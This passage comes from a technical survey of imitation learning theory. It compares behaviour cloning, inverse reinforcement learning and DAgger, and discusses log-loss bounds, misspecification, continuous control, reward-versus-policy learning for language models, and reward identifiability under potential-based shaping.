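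*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts cloning, IRL and DAgger into one framework. It treats each as a game in which an opponent looks for a function that distinguishes the learner from the expert, and the learner tries to ensure that no such function exists. The methods differ in the evidence the opponent may use. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the average difference per step that remains when training stops, the worst cases are as follows.

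| Method | What the opponent compares | What training requires | Extra cost, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cloning | Choices in the expert's situations | Demonstrations | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| IRL | Rewards over complete runs of each | Demonstrations and an environment to practise in | $\varepsilon T$ |
| DAgger | Choices in the learner's situations | An environment and an expert on call | $u\,\varepsilon T$ |

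The proof for IRL is short. Suppose training stops when the learner's runs and the expert's differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in average reward per step under every candidate reward. If the true reward is one of the candidates, the learner loses at most about $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps. The proof doesn't need to account separately for what follows a mistake, because the learner's runs already include the consequences.

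Swamy and colleagues use the cliff to show that a better proof could not remove the difference between cloning and IRL. Suppose that only the first step is dangerous, and that anyone who steps off stays at the bottom for the rest of the 100 steps. If a cloned policy steps off in 10 percent of runs but makes the other 99 decisions on the expert's path perfectly, its average error on that path is 0.001, yet it loses about 10 units on average. Under IRL, the same policy would differ from the expert by about 0.1 per step, because it spends almost all of one run in ten at the bottom. To reduce that difference to 0.001, the learner has to cut its falls to one run in a thousand, which reduces the average loss to 0.1.

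This is a better measure of failure, but the learner still has to do well on it. If the policy has a 0.1 percent chance of stepping off at every point along the path, it loses about 4.9 units whichever method trained it. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Where mistakes are irreversible, keeping the loss linear can require an error rate per action that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, which is hard to achieve even if the learner can practice or consult an expert.

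IRL's bound also assumes that the learner can find a policy that nearly wins the game. In the worst case, finding one requires an exponential search, which Swamy set out to avoid in a later thesis. Cloning requires only a separate choice at each step.

### When log loss removes the dependence on the horizon

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical reason to distrust cloning. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra replied with a paper called *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Their main result concerns cloning with log loss, the log-probability objective that language models also use. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it as follows. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner can represent and $n$ the number of demonstrated runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

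$$D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi_E}\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the distribution of complete runs under a policy, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$, a bound in which the horizon doesn't appear.

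The result has several conditions:

- The expert's own policy belongs to $\Pi$. In other words, the learner is able to represent the expert exactly.
- The demonstrations are independent, complete runs of the expert, and training finds the policy in $\Pi$ that makes them most likely.
- The loss is log loss. Squared error and simple counts of mistakes can do worse as the horizon grows, even when the other conditions hold.
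- The richness of the class, $\log|\Pi|$, doesn't itself grow with the horizon. This is reasonable if one network makes the decision at every step. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows at least in proportion to $T$.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is. If every step can cost up to 1, the possible loss still grows with $T$, though only linearly.

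The formula is for a finite set of policies, but the same kind of argument extends to infinite ones.

The two theorems are compatible. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and calculate how much damage it can do. The newer result concerns how low the error rate will be after training on $n$ runs. Log-probabilities add up over a run, so training with log loss on single actions also fits the policy to complete runs. A longer run also contains more of the expert's decisions, and each one is further evidence against a wrong policy.

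If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, $D_H^2$ is also an upper limit on the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrated runs and $\delta=0.01$, that chance is at most 0.37 percent, whether runs last 100 steps or 1,000. A departure adds at most $T$ to the cost, so the extra cost is at most 0.37 units over 100 steps and 3.7 over 1,000. This limit grows linearly with the length of the run, even though the learner neither practices the task nor asks the expert for further guidance.

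When its conditions hold, the result removes much of the classic argument for IRL, because a long horizon alone is no longer a reason to expect cloning to fail. The result is less useful when data is scarce. With three demonstrated runs instead of 10,000, the bound on the probability of a departure is about 12, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### When no available policy matches the expert

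The assumption most likely to fail is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues mention small models that copy the answers of larger ones, models of limited capacity trained on all the text on the internet, and robots that react only to the present moment when the expert also relied on memory. In each case the policy class is misspecified, and minimizing log loss can then produce a poor policy however much data is available.

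A small example shows how. Suppose that an expert gives one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens to each prompt and that the learner can only choose between two models. Model A reproduces the answer perfectly, except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each correct token a probability of one half. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.9995, on every prompt. The average log loss of a whole answer is

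$$\text{A: } 0.001\times 1000\times\log 2\approx 0.69,\qquad \text{B: } 1000\times(-\log 0.9995)\approx 0.50.$$

Cloning therefore picks B. But A reproduces 99.9 percent of the answers in full, while B reproduces only 61 percent because it has a small chance of error at each of a thousand tokens. More data wouldn't change the choice, since the comparison already uses the true averages. Log loss penalizes A's rare failure a thousand times, once for each token, even though the failure produces only one bad answer.

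Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If the best available policy is at a squared distance $m$ from the expert, cloning with log loss can end up at a distance of order $Tm$, up to the maximum. They also prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step must lose a factor proportional to $T$ in the worst case, so changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. Their worst case uses an exponentially small $m$, so it establishes a limit in principle but doesn't show that practical models come near it.

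The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator compares every pair of candidate policies by the probabilities they assign to complete runs. It limits how much a single run can count, so it would choose A in the example above. Its error is within a constant factor of the best available policy's, whatever the horizon. But it involves a min-max search over policies that is impractical for large models.

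IRL can repair this failure in some cases. A judge that reads whole answers would find A much harder to tell from the expert than B, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that the ρ-estimator resembles IRL methods, which also solve a min-max problem to bring the learner's runs closer to the expert's. The linear bound of Swamy and colleagues also holds for a limited policy class, because any difference the best policy can't remove is included in $\varepsilon$.

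But Rohatgi and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can't always bring the factor down to a constant or anything close to it. Their proof uses a simplified kind of language model, in which fixed features of the text determine the probability of each token, and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. It doesn't rule out some improvement, such as a factor that grows like the square root of $T$. The proof applies to any algorithm that learns only from samples of the expert's text. This includes IRL from demonstrations, because a model gets no further information about the expert by generating more of its own text. The proof doesn't apply when the learner can also see the probabilities that the expert gave to each token, as it can when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

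Supervised learning can reduce the factor modestly, from $T$ to $T/K$, if the model learns to predict blocks of $K$ tokens as units. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a vocabulary of two tokens, with data and computation that grow very quickly with $K$.

### When actions are continuous

The log-loss result also fails for most robots, for the more basic reason that their actions are continuous. A language model can give the expert's exact next token a probability close to 1, but a robot that copies a steering angle of 12.4 degrees will produce 12.41 or 12.38, never exactly 12.4. If matching the expert means choosing the identical action, the learner is always wrong. A useful theory has to account for how large the error is and whether the physical system shrinks small deviations or makes them grow.

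*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a case that looks easy. The system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly to changes in the state. The paper shows that even so, in some such problems, any smooth, deterministic learner has a larger error when it controls the system than some method could achieve on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding the same amount of noise to the learner's actions in every state doesn't help.

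Exponential growth in deviations is a different problem from the quadratic bound. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

A learner can make a stable system unstable by reacting to deviations in the wrong way. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't reveal which one it is in. Each expert's corrections work well in its own system but destabilise the other. Making no corrections would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated path must therefore react to deviations in a way that is wrong for one of the two systems, and in that system each reaction makes the next deviation larger.

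Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. The errors of ordinary cloning with squared-error loss kept growing. Taking random actions or no actions at all caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

IRL avoids this obstacle only if the learner can practise in the real system or an accurate simulator. The lower bound depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, and practice would soon reveal which of the two systems it is in. The theorem explicitly covers IRL methods that don't interact with the environment, so the bound still applies to a reward inferred offline from the same recordings. Where the system isn't stable to begin with, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential growth in error is unavoidable for every method that learns from expert recordings alone, whatever kind of policy it trains.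 This is the strongest theoretical argument for interaction in the literature on copying, but it supports any kind of interaction, including DAgger or training with a hand-written reward.

There are also cheaper repairs for the stable case:

- *Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking again. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error, probably because a stable system has time to settle before the policy reacts to it.
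- Diffusion policies, which build up an action gradually from random noise and can therefore vary how random they are from state to state. These also did better than ordinary cloning, and combining them with chunks did better still.
- Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Ordinary cloning is then sufficient even if the system would be unstable without the expert, provided that the expert's control is smooth and keeps it stable.

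Robot developers already use the first two. Simchowitz and colleagues show that these techniques can help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task, though the usual explanation for why they help is that human experts do the same task in several ways and a simple policy would average them. A developer whose robot drifts under a cloned policy should probably try them before building an IRL system.

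### Why the recovery argument is weaker for text

Language models work with discrete tokens, so the exponential failure of continuous control doesn't carry over to them, but quadratic growth can. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then use its own output instead. In the simplest version there are two symbols, and after one error the model stays on the wrong symbol until a second error puts it back. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, it outputs about 4.7 wrong symbols on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 when it always receives the correct previous symbol.

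A taxi that finds its way back to the main road is in the same state as one that never left it. But a language model can only append tokens, so a mistake stays in the state until the end of the answer. This rules out one standard way to prove that the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of reward, which is to show that the expert soon returns to the usual states.

An error may still lose little reward, depending on what the reward counts. If only the final answer to a mathematics problem matters, a model that detects a wrong step can correct it and continue, using only a few extra tokens. If the task is a short poem or a reply that someone reads as it appears, a later correction can't undo the mistake. A coding agent falls in between, since it can undo a bad change to a file, but the record of the change stays in its context.

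Matching experts is a stricter aim than reaching the right final answer. If the demonstrations are all polished texts, an answer with a visible correction looks unlike them, and a judge trained to tell the model's answers from the experts' will score it lower. IRL can then teach a model to avoid mistakes but does little to teach it to recover from them. Both IRL and cloning could teach recovery if the demonstrations showed experts making mistakes and correcting them.

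Practice also provides less new information in text generation than in driving. A driving policy learns through practice what happens after a wrong turn, whereas in text generation the next state is already known, because it is the current text plus the chosen token. Practice does let a language model train on its own imperfect drafts, scored as whole answers, but the value of this depends on how good the inferred reward is. The theoretical case for IRL on text therefore relies less on learning to recover from mistakes than on the reward being easier to learn than the policy, which may be true when recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

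## Theory: when a reward is easier to learn than a policy

The idea that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy is as old as IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. *Learning from humans*, an article in The Gradient, quotes their reason for doing so, that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is useful after training, but succinctness helps during training because a learner choosing among fewer candidates needs fewer demonstrations to find the right one.

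### A maze in seven bits

Suppose an agent in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid loses a point for every move until it reaches a goal cell. There are 100 possible goals, so naming one takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, or 7 in whole bits. A policy written as a table gives one of four moves for each of the 100 cells, which takes 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits in total. The learner is choosing among 100 rewards if it learns the reward, and among $4^{100}$ policies, about $10^{60}$, if it learns the policy.

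Now suppose an expert walks 18 moves from one corner of an open grid to the opposite corner and stops. A learner that knows the expert stops at the goal has found the reward, and with a map it can work out a shortest route from every other cell. A learner that fills in the table has 18 entries and no data for the other 81 cells outside the goal. In guarantees like the one Foster, Block and Misra proved for log loss, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and here that logarithm is 30 times larger for policies than for rewards.

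The comparison overstates the reward's advantage in two ways. First, the 7 bits don't include the map, which the learner must already have or discover by practice. Second, the table allows for policies that walk in circles. If the learner considers only one shortest-route policy per goal, there are 100 policies, and specifying one also takes 7 bits. The data savings come from restricting the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, and learning the reward first is one way to do that.

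Not every task has a simple reward, either. If each cell of the maze has its own penalty, with 256 possible values, the reward takes 800 bits, four times as many as the policy. Some tasks can't be expressed with the usual kind of reward, a *Markov reward*, which scores each action based only on the current state. Suppose a guard robot may patrol a circular corridor in either direction but must never turn round. If a Markov reward makes both patrols optimal, then both moves are optimal at every point, so a robot that shuffles back and forth scores just as well. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of trajectories. A reward that depends on the whole trajectory, as reward models for text usually do, can penalise the robot for turning round.

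### Why the detour should gain nothing

There is a serious objection to all this. A learner that infers a reward from data and then trains a policy on it can't end up knowing more about the expert than the data contained. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, put the point in terms of the *data-processing inequality*. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the learner wants to know about the expert's aims, $D$ for the data, $\hat r$ for the reward fitted to the data and $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained on that reward. Then

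$$I(\theta;\hat\pi)\ \le\ I(\theta;\hat r)\ \le\ I(\theta;D),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information but can't create any. Practice doesn't change this for a language model, which already knows its dynamics and gets the score for every practice run from $\hat r$.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the detour has no effect whatever. Their main theorem is about comparisons, in which people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for a prompt $x$. The direct method treats the policy's own log-probability as the reward and fits it to the choices:

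$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_i\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)\big).$$

The detour fits a separate reward to the same choices and then runs reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus $H$:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad \hat\pi_{\text{RL}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]+H(\pi).$$

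If the rewards in $\mathcal R$ are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies in $\Pi$, then $\hat\pi_{\text{RL}}=\hat\pi$.

The proof has two steps. First, both fits maximise the same expression over the same set of functions, so they produce the same function, and $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Second, with an entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential of $\log\hat\pi$ is $\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as the direct method. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 3$, and reinforcement learning makes A three times as likely as B, which is the same 75 to 25 percent split that the direct method gives.

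The theorem holds for any amount of data, however badly the data covers the possible answers. It requires both methods to find the exact optimum, and it leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from a starting model. A second theorem includes the penalty, which turns the direct method into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular way of training on comparisons without a reward model. This version also requires that the best policies of any kind belong to $\Pi$. The most important assumption is that the two classes match. This is plausible because developers commonly build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing only the last layer.

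The maximum-entropy model gives each answer a probability of $\exp(r)/Z$. If the reward $r$ is some policy's log-probability, the exponentials sum to one, so $Z$ is 1. Fitting the reward to demonstrations then means maximising the log-probability of the expert's answers, which is equivalent to SFT.

Swamy and colleagues prove something similar for *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), a method that trains a model to favour the expert's answers over answers it generated itself. In a version with a linear loss, the gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term for the generated answers, and that term averages to zero:

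$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

On average, then, linear SPIN makes the same updates as SFT, and the generated answers add only noise. This holds for any class of policies. But the original version of SPIN uses a logistic loss, which weights some answers more than others, so the theorem doesn't show that it is pointless.

### The reward inside a copied model

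If SFT and IRL can coincide, a fine-tuned model should already contain a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it does and try to use it. They start from IQ-Learn, the form of IRL without a classifier that Wulfmeier and colleagues tested on T5. IQ-Learn works with a function $Q(s,a)$, which scores an action by its reward plus the value of everything that can follow. With $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ as the value of a state, the policy is $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. For one expert answer of $T$ tokens, the objective is

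$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The values cancel in pairs along the text, leaving the SFT objective. This equality requires that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, that the value at the end of the text is zero, and that the method adds no penalty on the reward.

The same algebra gives a reward for each token. A token's log-probability equals its reward plus the change in $V$ from one state to the next, and over a whole answer those changes add up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore use the log-probabilities themselves as rewards. One difficulty is that log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy can raise its score just by writing less. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

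$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token receives a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example, a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

They then fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers and trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the result to the plain SFT model in 55 to 67 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark. SPIN, trained on the same examples, won 51 to 59 percent. Without the halfway checkpoint, the method won 40 to 51 percent, so it was usually worse than the model it started from.

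How can a reward that came out of the copied model improve on that model? If training penalises distance from the SFT model with weight $\beta$, the best policy for this reward is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}\times\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{half}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The method continues in the direction fine-tuning was already moving. It needs no new information about the expert, so it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. But it shows that stopping at the likelihood optimum can leave some of the demonstrations' value unused.

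Li and colleagues also argue that the reward is at least as stable as the policy, because near the optimum a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward. Their theorem assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence with SFT omits. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

### Learning the simple thing first

The equivalence theorems predict that training on comparisons directly should do as well as training through a reward model. In practice the reward model usually wins. Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by a *generation-verification gap*. Their explanation has two conditions:

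- The true reward is simpler than the policy that is optimal for it.
- Training finds simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both.

The second condition is needed because the reward and policy classes may be equally large, in which case counting candidates, as in the maze, gives the reward no advantage. But neural networks tend to find simple functions first, for reasons that researchers still dispute. If that holds for rewards, the first stage searches a small set $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$ of simple rewards. Reinforcement learning then turns the chosen reward into a policy, so the whole procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that the result is then the maximum-likelihood policy within that smaller set, provided that the policy class can represent the optimum exactly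 and that the best policy in the set corresponds to a simple reward.

The same thing happens in the maze example, where 100 sensible policies replace the original $10^{60}$. In principle a developer could impose the same restriction on direct training, but nobody knows a practical way to do so except by learning the reward and then optimising it. In the thesis, Swamy describes learning the reward first as trading computation for data, which is attractive because computing power is growing faster than the supply of human data.

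Even if each reward corresponds to one policy, the policy can be harder to learn because the correspondence is hard to compute in one direction. Going from a reward to its policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, which in the maze means planning a route from every cell. A policy's log-probabilities are a $Q$ function up to a constant for each state, so they must already contain the results of that planning. A network that learns them from data has to learn the consequences of each token along with the goal. Li and colleagues can extract their reward only after SFT has learned the more complicated policy, so it can't provide the saving in data that comes from learning the simpler reward first.

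### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries. Starting from that checkpoint, they used the same set of about 93,000 comparisons to train a policy directly with DPO and, separately, a reward model with one added layer. In the indirect method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. The optimiser and its settings were the same throughout, so the only difference was the data used in the final stage.

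Learning a reward model first clearly worked better than training the policy directly. With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting summaries beat the human-written references 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the directly trained policy's summaries did. A second pass of direct training didn't close the gap. The reward model could even improve a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons. The two-step method also did better on the training objective itself, so its advantage didn't come merely from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

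The researchers considered five other explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| Freshly generated answers are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, so they add no information |
| Direct training strays too far from the starting model | Both methods used the same penalty, and earlier work that strengthened it for DPO closed only part of the gap |
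| The detour is an easier optimisation problem | Both used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the generated data barely helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | The reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the summaries came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They do, but they also rank familiar kinds of answers better, and that needs explaining too |

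The case against the first explanation is the weakest because it rests on the data-processing inequality. By the same reasoning, the reward model would also be useless, which the experiments contradict. A network with limited computation may well learn more from fresh samples even if they contain no new information in principle. Swamy and colleagues concede that they can't conclusively rule out the rival factors.

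They have more direct evidence that judging summaries is simple. They used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of $N$ summaries from the same policy, and repeated this with policies of different sizes. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. This is expected if a small network can represent the reward. But the experiment doesn't measure the gap, because it didn't establish how large a network must be to *write* good summaries, and the amount of data may have limited every reward model.

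Two of the tests deliberately removed the gap. In one, summaries could contain only two words, so writing them required hardly any planning. Learning a reward first then gained at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Even a simple scorer for that task would have to store the reference for every post, and a policy that had stored the reference could copy it out. Learning a reward first gained nothing here, although the policy still had room to improve, since another round of direct training helped slightly.

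Both results fit the explanation's predictions, which could well have turned out wrong. But the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. The reward model is not given the reference for a new post, so it may have failed because the reward was impossible to learn, regardless of how hard writing is compared with judging.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

All of these experiments used comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues remark that the same argument applies to SFT. In theory they are right, because restricting the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards helps no matter what kind of data the reward is learned from. They also cite several studies in which a learned reward improved on SFT, which are the most direct evidence about learning from demonstrations.

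But the advantage of learning a reward first is probably smaller with demonstrations than with comparisons. A comparison provides at most one bit about a pair of complete answers, so direct training with DPO has to infer which of the 50 or so tokens made one answer better. A demonstration shows the expert's choice at every token. Cloning therefore gets much more information than DPO does, which leaves less room for a reward model to improve on it.

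Comparisons and demonstrations also differ in their bad examples. Comparisons include rejected answers, often written by similar models on the same prompt, so a reward model has to learn what people prefer. Demonstrations contain only good answers, so the judge's bad examples come from the learner. The simplest rule that separates the experts' answers from the language model's may be about punctuation or favourite phrases. In that case, a preference for simple rewards is a handicap, because training will find that rule first.

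### When only the reward is simple

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest theoretical case for learning rewards from demonstrations. They consider questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem with millions of valid write-ups. An expert gives one correct answer to each training question, and the learner must then answer new questions correctly. It doesn't have to match the expert's style or choice among equally good answers.

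Guarantees for cloning assume that the expert's policy belongs to a small class $\Pi$. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the true reward belongs to a small class $\mathcal R$, and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. For an expert who is always right, this is a weaker assumption. Each policy defines a reward that counts an answer as correct if the policy might give it, so any class of policies gives a class of rewards that is no larger. But a small class of rewards doesn't imply a small class of policies, because even a single answer key with two correct answers per question is compatible with infinitely many experts.

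Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions has two candidate answer keys. Under the true key, only "no" is correct, so the expert always answers "no". Under the other key, both answers are correct. If the learner considers every policy that is correct under either key, then a policy that answers "no" on the training questions and "yes" on all others has the highest possible likelihood. This policy is nearly always wrong at test time when most test questions are new.

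Maximum likelihood can still fail if we consider only one policy per key, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that the key accepts. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true key accepts 101 of them, a false key accepts 100, and the expert always gives the only answer that both accept. The false key's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100, and the true key's policy gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false key however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is right 1 percent of the time.

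These examples are warnings about the principle, not predictions that SFT will fail this way. In the first, always answering "no" also maximizes the likelihood, and a neural network would probably learn to do that. In the second, a network that could put all its probability on the expert's answer would do so.

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every candidate key, starting at 1. For each question it does the following:

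1. Give the answer that has the greatest total weight of keys accepting it.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every key that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every key that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, even though it never receives feedback on whether its own answers are correct. Because it chooses the answer with the most support, the weight added in step 3 is never more than the weight removed in step 2, so the total never exceeds $|\mathcal R|$. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true key, so more than $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes would push that key's weight above the total. With a million candidate keys, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces. A majority vote without the doubling can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal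 R|$.

In both examples above, this learner is right from the first question without having to identify the true key, because it picks the answer that every key accepts. If the task allows $k$ attempts per question and only the best one counts, a variant makes at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$ mistakes. For random training questions, the number of demonstrations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of a perfect expert grows like $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$. If the expert is sometimes wrong, this number can grow like $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$.

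Joshi and colleagues point out that neither cloning nor recovering the true reward could have achieved this. If every answer is correct, any learner gets full marks without data, but cloning still fails because no amount of data reveals how the expert would choose on questions the expert hasn't answered. The true reward can't always be recovered either, since watching an expert who always says "no" doesn't reveal whether "yes" would also have been right. The method belongs with Abbeel and Ng's loop, which also aims to do well under every reward that remains possible. Joshi and colleagues reserve the name IRL for attempts to recover the true reward, but their method is a form of IRL in the wider sense.

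The method isn't yet practical for language models. A reward model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32N}$ settings, and a direct implementation has to store a weight for every one. The number of demonstrations needed is manageable because it grows only with the exponent. Joshi and colleagues leave open which reward class to use and whether an approximation would beat SFT.

### How to tell whether the gap is there

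The two lines of theory give different reasons why a policy can be more complicated than a reward. The maze policy has to contain the results of planning, while the question-answering policy has to contain the expert's arbitrary choices among correct answers, which can make cloning harder even when there is nothing to plan. A developer can look for either problem by checking whether a reward reaches a useful accuracy with fewer demonstrations than a policy.

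A simpler version of this test needs no reinforcement learning. The developer clones the expert, trains judges of several sizes to tell the expert's answers from the clone's, and has each judge pick the best of, say, 25 new answers from the clone. If even a small judge picks answers that beat the clone's average on a measure the developer trusts, the demonstrations contain something that cloning missed. If no judge does, there may be no gap, or the judges may have learned to recognise style.

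In some tasks, there is little reason to expect a reward to be easier to learn than a policy. Naming the object in a photograph is a single decision with one right answer. A program that can check any of 1,000 labels can also find the right one by trying them all, so learning to check is unlikely to be much easier than learning to name. When the aim is to reproduce an author's style or simulate how a population of users behaves, the expert's arbitrary choices are part of the task, and a reward that ignored them would be wrong. A simple reflex, such as braking at a red light, may be easier to copy than to derive from a driver's preferences about time, fines and safety.

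The gap should also stop mattering once there is enough data to determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues looked for this effect by training on different fractions of their comparisons, but the advantage of learning a reward first stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points throughout. They conclude that 93,000 comparisons are far too few to determine a good policy for summarising forum posts. Other causes could also produce a constant advantage, so the result doesn't confirm their explanation. A stronger test would use enough data that the advantage should start to shrink if they are right.

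## Theory: what behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

Enough demonstrations can determine the expert's policy, at least in the situations the expert visits, but many different rewards may explain that policy equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already treated this degeneracy as a key issue in 2000. The extreme case is the reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore, as The Gradient points out, always a possible solution. The same goes for any constant reward if all runs last equally long. (If they don't, a constant penalty per step is a real preference for short runs.)

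A learner can rule out the trivial solution of a constant reward fairly easily. Under the maximum-entropy model, a driver with that reward would pick routes at random, which real drivers don't do. Other ambiguities remain after this test, and whether they cause harm depends on how the developer intends to use the reward.

### Two rewards, one driver

Suppose a taxi at junction A can turn left onto a motorway or right onto a back street, and both lead to the destination. The driver cares only about time, so the motorway costs 3 points, the back street costs 6, and the turns are free. Now give each place $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

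$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential-based shaping*. Take $\gamma=1$, a potential of 10 for the motorway and zero for everywhere else.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turn left at A | 0 | 10 |
| Drive along the motorway | −3 | −13 |
| Turn right at A | 0 | 0 |
| Drive along the back street | −6 | −6 |
| **Total by motorway** | **−3** | **−3** |
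| **Total by back street** | **−6** | **−6** |

The shaped reward makes the driver appear to love joining the motorway and hate being on it, but the best route is the same because the 10 points gained on joining are lost on leaving. On longer routes, the potentials in between also cancel, so shaping adds the same amount to every route between the same two points. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping never changes which policy is best.

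Noise in the driver's choices doesn't help to separate these two rewards, because a maximum-entropy driver takes the back street on about 5 percent of trips under either one. The noise does show how strong the preference is. A perfect driver would always take the motorway, whether the back street's reward was 4 points lower or 600. If a noisy driver takes the back street on 5 percent of trips, the difference is about 3 points, provided the learner knows how noisy the driver is.

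### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this criterion to work out what different kinds of data leave ambiguous about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person who produced it.

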